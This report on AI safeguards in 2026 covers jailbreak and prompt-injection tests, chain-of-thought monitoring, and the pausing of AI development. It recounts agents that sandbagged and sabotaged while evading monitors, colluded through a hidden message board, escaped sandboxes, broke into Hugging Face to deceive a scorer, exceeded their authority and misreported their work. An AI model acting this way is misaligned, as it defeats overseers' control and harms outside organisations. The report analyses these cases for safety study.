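Filters also let a developer offer the same model to different people with different restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards are a technical mitigation, but they also slow adoption for a few of the riskiest uses only.

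OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without these filters to measure the model alone. It also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that someone else's AI agent will read. Sol resisted 96.23% of OpenAI's own automated attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Gray Swan, an outside security company, used 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions to estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Its estimate was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold drop.

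The two results are not directly comparable because the attacks differ, but persistence helps explain why a defence can look much better in one than in the other. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success. An attacker who tries 15 times then has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979<sup>15</sup>). After 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 88%. Such a defence does a lot to stop casual abuse but little to stop a patient attacker, unless the developer also notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

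Filters offer no protection once a model's weights are public. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill. A filter on a closed model may therefore delay public access to a dangerous skill by less than a year. Removing dangerous material from the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to undo in an open model.

### Monitoring in use

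Misalignment monitors check the model for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, while filters mostly check what the user is doing. The monitors are therefore a defence against loss of control, and they can also reduce the risk that a company's internal use of AI goes unobserved. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, the company now monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computing power. A similar system for internal use alerts staff, who can stop the work.

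Much technical mitigation depends on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A monitor that reads this reasoning may catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

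OpenAI's tests of Astra bore this out. The company placed the model in situations where it might misbehave and checked whether its reasoning contained the information a monitor would need to catch it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* describes tests under both ordinary conditions and adversarial ones, in which OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection. Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of earlier models. Under adversarial conditions, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors. Astra also has more control over what its reasoning contains. The trade publication Forkast reports a score of 60.9% on that measure, up from 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers from this that the danger may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

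So one safeguard improved while another got worse. OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded its monitors largely when told to, and that it breaks rules less often than Sol when it isn't instructed to. Whether the model and its monitors are safer together depends on the size of each change. Hypothetically, if Sol misbehaves in 10 out of a million tasks and monitors miss 20% of those cases, two go unnoticed. If Astra misbehaves in only five but monitors miss 40%, two still go unnoticed.

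Less revealing reasoning also casts some doubt on the simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour there by judging the model's chain of thought. Part of the 53% fall could mean that Astra wrote down less evidence of misbehaviour rather than misbehaved less. The planted-flag test avoids this problem because it counted the model's actions.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra has a "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures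 Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* forecasts that within a year, monitoring a model's written reasoning will very probably no longer serve the purpose developers now use it for.

### Societal resilience

Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever system caused it. It includes faster repair of software flaws, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and shared reporting of serious incidents. These measures work equally well when the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus makes resilience a separate area of research, arguing that the growing number of incidents shows prevention alone is not enough.

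The effect of technical mitigation is hard to measure because the benefit is damage that never happens. New AI models have abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, which suggests how much work there is to do. Finding these flaws helps if defenders find them first, but software becomes safer only as fast as people fix it and install the fixes.

The Singapore Consensus also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, developers had not applied what they already knew, and better research would not have helped. Published test results are therefore a better guide to what a safeguard can do than to what it does across an industry.

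### Why layers do not simply multiply

Suppose that a developer practising defence-in-depth combines three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that all three have the same blind spot, which covers 5% of dangerous cases, and that each misses 10% of the rest independently. The share that gets through is

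0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%

That is about 50 times as much. A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would barely reduce the total, to 5.0%. Halving the blind spot would reduce it to 2.6%.

In general, the chance that every layer of protection fails is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use this method in *AI Survival Stories* to estimate the risk that AI destroys humanity. They count four layers: a scientific barrier to very powerful AI, a worldwide ban on it, successful alignment, and successful oversight. If each has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. Most of the disagreement is over these inputs, but it also matters that they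 are conditional. A model that has defeated alignment training because it understands what its trainers want to see is also more likely to defeat the people overseeing it.

Current safeguards could easily share a blind spot. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that many of the card's evaluators belong to the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. In Chen and colleagues' project, Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the automated researchers and the monitors that checked them. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating, and none of the 39 became a reported result, but that count excludes any cheating the monitors missed. OpenAI relied on the chain of thought both to monitor Astra and to grade it in simulation.

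Its system card also has rare evidence on how two real layers combine. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Share of tasks with a misaligned outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
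|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's failures by more than half. If it had done the same for Astra, the bottom right-hand figure would be 3.4% × 8.0 / 18.8, or about 1.4%. The actual figure is twice that, so multiplying the separate improvements from the policy and from switching to Astra would have been too optimistic. This is most likely because Astra's training had already removed many of the failures that asking for approval would have prevented. For instance, the policy did not reduce data leaks, which Astra caused in 4.3% of the relevant tasks without it and 4.5% with it. The two models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so the exact numbers will not carry over to normal use.

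Safeguards combine best when they fail for different reasons. For example, an agent without access to a bank account cannot make an unauthorised payment from it, whatever the agent has learned and even if no one can follow its reasoning.

### Can mitigation raise total risk?

Some people object that mitigation can increase total harm even when it works, because people respond by using AI more. If a safeguard halves the harm per use and use then triples, total harm is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. In general, a safeguard that removes a share *m* of the harm per use lowers total harm as long as use grows by less than a factor of 1 / (1 − *m*). Use would have to double to cancel out a 50% reduction in harm per use, and grow tenfold to cancel out a 90% reduction.

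With the confirmation policy in place, the failure rate in OpenAI's office tasks fell from 8.0% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra. If that carried over to real offices, use would have to grow more than about 2.7-fold for the total number of failures to rise. Growth on that scale is quite possible. The Singapore Consensus reports that revenue from frontier models has grown more than fivefold in a year.

However, only the growth in use that mitigation causes should count against it. Suppose that use would have quadrupled anyway, and that safer models push the increase to fivefold. Harm would still rise over the year, to 5 × 3/8, or about 1.9 times its original level, but that is less than half the fourfold level it would have reached without the improvement. The extra use also brings benefits, which this calculation leaves out.

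Mitigation probably does cause some of the growth in adoption. The Singapore Consensus names worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, and presents progress on safety as a way to remove them. The objection is therefore most serious where organisations are waiting for reassurance before adopting AI. These organisations may also give a safer agent more important work and wider permissions, which increases the damage from each remaining failure. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that if AI developers ever achieved reliable oversight, the temptation to give up a little control for a lot more power could be overwhelming. Slower adoption is a partial answer, because a hospital can install the safer version of a tool without extending it to riskier tasks.

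### False assurance and better products

A safeguard can also do damage if people overestimate it. Suppose a bank's AI agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, and staff who check its work catch 90% of these mistakes, so one task in 10,000 has a mistake that nobody catches. The agent then does very well in a new test, partly because it detects that it is being tested, and the bank stops the checks because it thinks they are unnecessary. Uncaught serious mistakes become ten times as common, although the agent has not changed.

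This is a good reason to interpret test results carefully, but it does not make untested models safer. Companies released AI models before good tests existed and would probably keep doing so without them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* likewise argues only that some of the card's conclusions are too confident, not that the model is unsafe. The bank's mistake was to remove an independent layer of checks because of one score. It could have kept them until it had enough records from its own use of the agent.

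A different complaint is that safety research helps to sell AI. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, note that alignment techniques were arguably crucial in making AI reliable enough for commercial success. They cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that rewards answers people rate highly. It taught chatbots to be useful as well as to decline harmful requests, and the resulting income can help pay for stronger models.

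The weight this deserves depends on the kind of mitigation. Companies have a strong commercial reason to make their products follow instructions, so a safety researcher who declined to work on that might delay it only briefly. They have less reason to add monitoring, which uses computing power and gives most customers nothing they would notice. Chen and colleagues' methods lie in between. They largely preserved the models' general abilities without having to improve them, but a less deceptive model is also easier to sell. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves regard accident prevention as promising on its face, because people who learn to prevent small accidents may learn something about preventing catastrophic ones.

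### Accidents as warnings

One argument against mitigation assumes that it works well. Cappelen and colleagues, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, imagine that in 2030 a company builds an AI system capable of destroying a small city. A safeguard stops it, and nobody halts further development. By 2040 companies have built a system that can get past the old safeguard and destroy humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned such research in time.

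Invented figures show why this is hard to dismiss. Suppose a safeguard prevents an accident that would have killed 100,000 people, but also lowers the chance of a lasting ban by one percentage point. If such a ban would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 800,000 lives, which is eight times the number saved.

The conclusion depends on the two probabilities, which are both unknown. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the downside is hard to estimate, and they do not conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. They recommend "accident leveraging", or preparing to turn an accident into support for a ban. They add that people who find this convincing may have reason to prefer laws that make AI companies pay for accidents over licences that prevent them.

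Sterri and Skjelbred accept that a ban may be necessary but doubt that accidents will bring one about. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable fault, and after a very large one it might be too late to act. There may also be no warning if dangerous models fake good behavior until they are powerful enough to stop. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be needed. Finally, they argue that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will not be very persuasive when they demand action after it.

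In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want more effort put into the steps between an accident and a policy. On this reading, their advice is compatible with technical mitigation, since the same government can pay for better safeguards and draft a law to use if those safeguards fail.

Their story also assumes that nobody notices an averted disaster, but a monitor that stops an attack can leave a record of it, and their own proposal covers near accidents as well as accidents. Lesser incidents can also prompt changes. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in with stricter controls on training and testing, and designed the planted-flag test to check for the same kind of behaviour. These measures fall far short of a ban on research, so anyone who thinks that only a ban is enough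 can reply that the warning was too mild.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder AI becomes to remove. If good safeguards lead hospitals, banks and ministries to depend on AI, a government that later receives a clear warning will find it harder to act on. A country that improved its safeguards but adopted AI more slowly would have fewer systems to remove.

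## What happened when developers held systems back?

Holding back an unreleased model is easier than removing AI from hospitals and banks that depend on it. In February 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model that could turn a short prompt into a passable news story. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published only the smallest version at first and withheld the full model, which was about 12 times as large.

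OpenAI released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile it built a program to detect the model's writing, and outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented misuse, but GPT-2 may also have been fairly harmless, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. The delay had also become much less useful by then, because two young researchers had published a replica of the full model in August.

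### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a broad public release. It gave the model only to selected companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as an update to that model. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 too, but in June it offered the public Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this kind and never got one without those safeguards. How much that helped depends on how many flaws the selected companies fixed before attackers got similar hacking capabilities from another source.

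On 12 June, almost immediately after the public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, making it one of the few government restrictions in 2026 on a company's internal use of its models.

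The stated reason for the suspension was a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found the jailbreak. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. If so, a determined attacker could have switched to another model, and the suspension would have protected people much less than the government hoped.

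Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with officials on risks that neither side disclosed. On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic could withdraw and later restore Fable 5 only because it had never published the weights.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction at about the same time. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

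### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) analyses the agents' conduct. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

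The problem began in training two months earlier, according to OpenAI. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. It tried to break into an internal service from which agents could install software. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note there, asking for a file it could not reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

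In late June, agents took control of the same service during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day and repaired the flaws it had found. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise how important the message board was, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

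On 8 July, agents started a new message board and got back onto the internet. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

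The agents could have cheated without attacking anyone, because within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden flag for any task. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The agents therefore began joint projects to deceive the scorer, and one of these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents also joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assignment.

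OpenAI describes the agents as searching for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. On this second reading, removing the answers from the internet would not have removed the incentive to attack.

The agents got in through flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login credentials that were visible on the public internet. They first ran their own commands on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. On 13 July they changed private source code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

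Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert because agents were also attacking its infrastructure. It linked the two cases on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

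Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in the version sold to customers, played a smaller part. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. Agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for breaking out of a task's set-up, which made them more likely to do it again.

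Much of this account relies on what OpenAI reported. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, focused on 7–13 July, and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier training incidents or verify OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their own report. METR has since argued for deeper access in such cases, including the ability to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

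### Pauses in training

OpenAI disabled the evaluation on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused internal use of its frontier models wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these projects one by one and let some resume under new controls.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Engineers used the time to isolate the research systems more strictly, attack them in search of weaknesses and extend monitoring. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first. It said the changes had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that monitored models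 use. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic's position changed over the same month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

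OpenAI's stricter controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert came far sooner than in July, when 11 days passed between agents reaching the internet and the alert that exposed the break-in. The shutdown still seems too slow by the standard of OpenAI's August procedure, which required staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

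OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found faulty settings and previously unknown software flaws. Some of these weaknesses let agents move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This conclusion doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

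On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review had found further weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

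Such reviews may become routine. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Amodei, its chief executive, reported this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company promised to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the policy required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had made such a commitment over hacking before. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

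In further tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests for such attacks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI released Astra to the public in early September, about four weeks after the announcement, but without its most advanced hacking functions. It gave those only to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems.

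The delay probably explains only part of Astra's better behaviour. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training. The four-week delay was long enough to test the finished safeguards and strengthen some of them, but work on the model's underlying behaviour had started long before.

OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October to handle complex tasks with less human help, but shelved the launch in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its authority without checking back and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It was also less "lazy" than its predecessor when a task became difficult, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence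 and staying within bounds. The research model that attacked Hugging Face had also been persistent.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The reports gave no new launch date. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users, which implies that a model can fall short of that standard and still run inside the company.

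### Where the incidents arose

The table classifies the main cases in 2026 in which agents reached outside systems without permission.

| Incident | What the agents reached | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | The internet, and Hugging Face through exposed credentials | Training and other research runs |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face, plus an application and a storage account on two other services | Testing |
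| Anthropic, from April | Three organisations | Testing |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A public chatbot | Training |
| OpenAI, known by September | An Australian health system database | Before release; exact stage unclear |
| OpenAI, known by September | US government websites | Unclear |

In July, Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls such incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe, and argues that every frontier company should act as if that attack had been its own.

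The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian news report, says that agents collecting data on American government websites went beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. It does not specify who was using the agents, which makes these cases harder to classify.

Ordinary internal use could produce similar incidents. OpenAI has described testing a long-running model on a realistic research problem, training a small language model in as few steps as possible. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped.

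The table covers only a small part of the record. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, and some of those cases may have come from customers' use. Incidents in customer use may also be under-reported, because companies can search their own training and test records more easily than they can reconstruct what happened on a customer's computer.

### What slower adoption would have prevented

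Slower public adoption would not have directly prevented any of the four incidents that clearly arose in training or testing, because no customer took part in them. Better isolation, a prompt response to the message board in May, or stopping the evaluation after the alert on 27 June could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

Customers had a better-guarded version of Sol than OpenAI's own testers. OpenAI had removed the filters for testing so that it could measure the models alone. It later reran such tests with the instructions and settings it uses in its coding product. In preliminary results, attacks on systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their earlier rate. Delaying a release may therefore lead to more of the kind of testing that produced these incidents, unless the developer secures its test systems first.

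Misuse is different because an attacker needs access to the model. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so it matters how many hostile people can try. OpenAI gave fewer of them the chance by reserving the advanced hacking functions for selected testers, while everyone else could use the model for other work. The restrictions on Mythos worked the same way.

Holding back a release can also protect customers from a model's misbehaviour. A fault that is tolerable in a small internal trial may be unacceptable in a product that handles far more tasks. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from its failures, but not from those of the older model they continued to use.

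### Comparison with an unrestricted release

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to everyone in April. A period without major attacks afterwards is only weak evidence that the restriction worked, and it doesn't show that the model was safe to release either. Even if an unrestricted release would have caused one major attack a year on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none in the first two months would be e<sup>−1/6</sup>, or about 85%.

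Comparing restricted models with unrestricted ones does not show whether restrictions reduce harm, because developers restrict the models they consider most dangerous. Those models could cause more harm than others even if every restriction helped. The suspension of Fable 5 comes closer to an experiment, since the public had the model, lost it for 19 days and then got it back. But attackers could use other models during the suspension, and 19 days is too short to learn much about rare events.

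The training pauses left better evidence because they produced repairs people can inspect. In September, OpenAI's test agents found real ways out of its research systems, and the company closed them before restarting training. It could have run the same tests without pausing, but models in training might then have used those routes while engineers were still closing them. Nobody knows whether any would have done so or how much damage they might have caused. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Both are forecasts about stronger models, and the July attack caused little economic damage and injured nobody.

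## How much safety does extra time buy?

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September allowed it to repair its research systems. A year's delay would have to produce enough knowledge about AI to make later models less dangerous, which is harder to inspect than repairs. How much the delay helped would depend on safety productivity, which nobody has measured.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out what follows from different values of it. His model covers one AI company and one kind of catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

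### From computing power to protection

At full speed, the company uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research (which produces stronger models) and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

Capability research speeds up as it gets more computing power and as the company's own models get better at helping. Progress is therefore slow for about a year and then very fast. In an 18-month takeoff, the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

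Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both state hazard and step hazard:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

If *S* is zero, the last factor is 1 and there is no protection. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

Computing power can only partly replace time. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from activities such as studying models already in use. The other half speeds up with more computing power, but with diminishing returns. If a company moved all its computing power into safety research, that research would get 20 times its usual share, but safety knowledge would grow only 2.74 times as fast.

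A regulator in this model has to commit to two limits before it knows how weak safety research is. A risk ceiling limits the hazard in any month, and a development deadline limits how late the company may reach each level of capability, since a rival could overtake a company that fell too far behind. If safety research is weak, staying under the ceiling takes longer than the deadline allows.

### A worked scenario

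Gan takes his main inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the deadline is 12 months. The hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. At full speed, the hazard passes that ceiling after 13 months and ends at 1.20 a month.

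Gan can then check whether the two promises are compatible:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months (the exact product before rounding).
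3. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months.
4. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

He assumes what he calls the fitted productivity, at which a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the true productivity is less than 0.57 times that, no policy can keep both promises. Even above that threshold, there may be no policy that works, because the calculation assumes the company can spend everything on safety for 30 months and still develop its models.

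Gan therefore looks for a policy that the company could carry out. In "learn-then-replay", the company puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then develops its models along the original path, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so keeping capability research at its original pace takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety.

This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the first year yields about 2.8 halvings and the next 18 months about 4.0. The total is one halving more than in the list above, because training the final model also carries step hazard, which doubles the danger. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of the first two years and 13% of the value over five years.

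A regulator with better evidence could choose something cheaper. The table compares three versions of the policy.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk at fitted productivity | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
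| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

If the regulator were sure that research is at least as productive as the fitted value implies, it could choose the last policy and cut the customers' loss by more than two-thirds. But that policy would fail if research were any less productive, while the first would still work with productivity almost a third lower.

The ceiling alone guarantees very little safety. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly higher than the risk at full speed. The simulated risks are much lower because the company learns enough to keep its hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

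### Where the numbers come from

All these percentages rest on judgments, not measurements. AI Futures Project offers its figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. It guesses that a good system of risk assessment could reduce the risk from 75% to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan interprets this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, then calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to achieve it.

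Gan started from a guess that a year's delay makes AI much safer, so the scenario is not evidence that it does. The scenario is more useful for showing how wrong that guess could be before the promises fail.

Many people would start from a much lower risk. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. When he reruns the scenario with lower risks, the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the final model's hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling would take 3.6 halvings, and 0.35 of the fitted productivity could be enough.

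A slower takeoff also helps with feasibility, but it makes customers lose much more value under learn-then-replay. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers wait 48 months for service under the safest version and lose 43% of five-year value.

The most fragile assumption seems to be that knowledge gained from today's models will protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the time the final model is built, the safest version needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69. A regulator might then have to abandon one of the promises even if safety research went as well as Gan assumes.

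### If safety research achieves little

If safety research provides no protection, slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Gan tests this by reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which leaves 7.7% for capability research. Takeoff then ends in month 30 instead of month 18, and the risk rises from 75% to about 80%.

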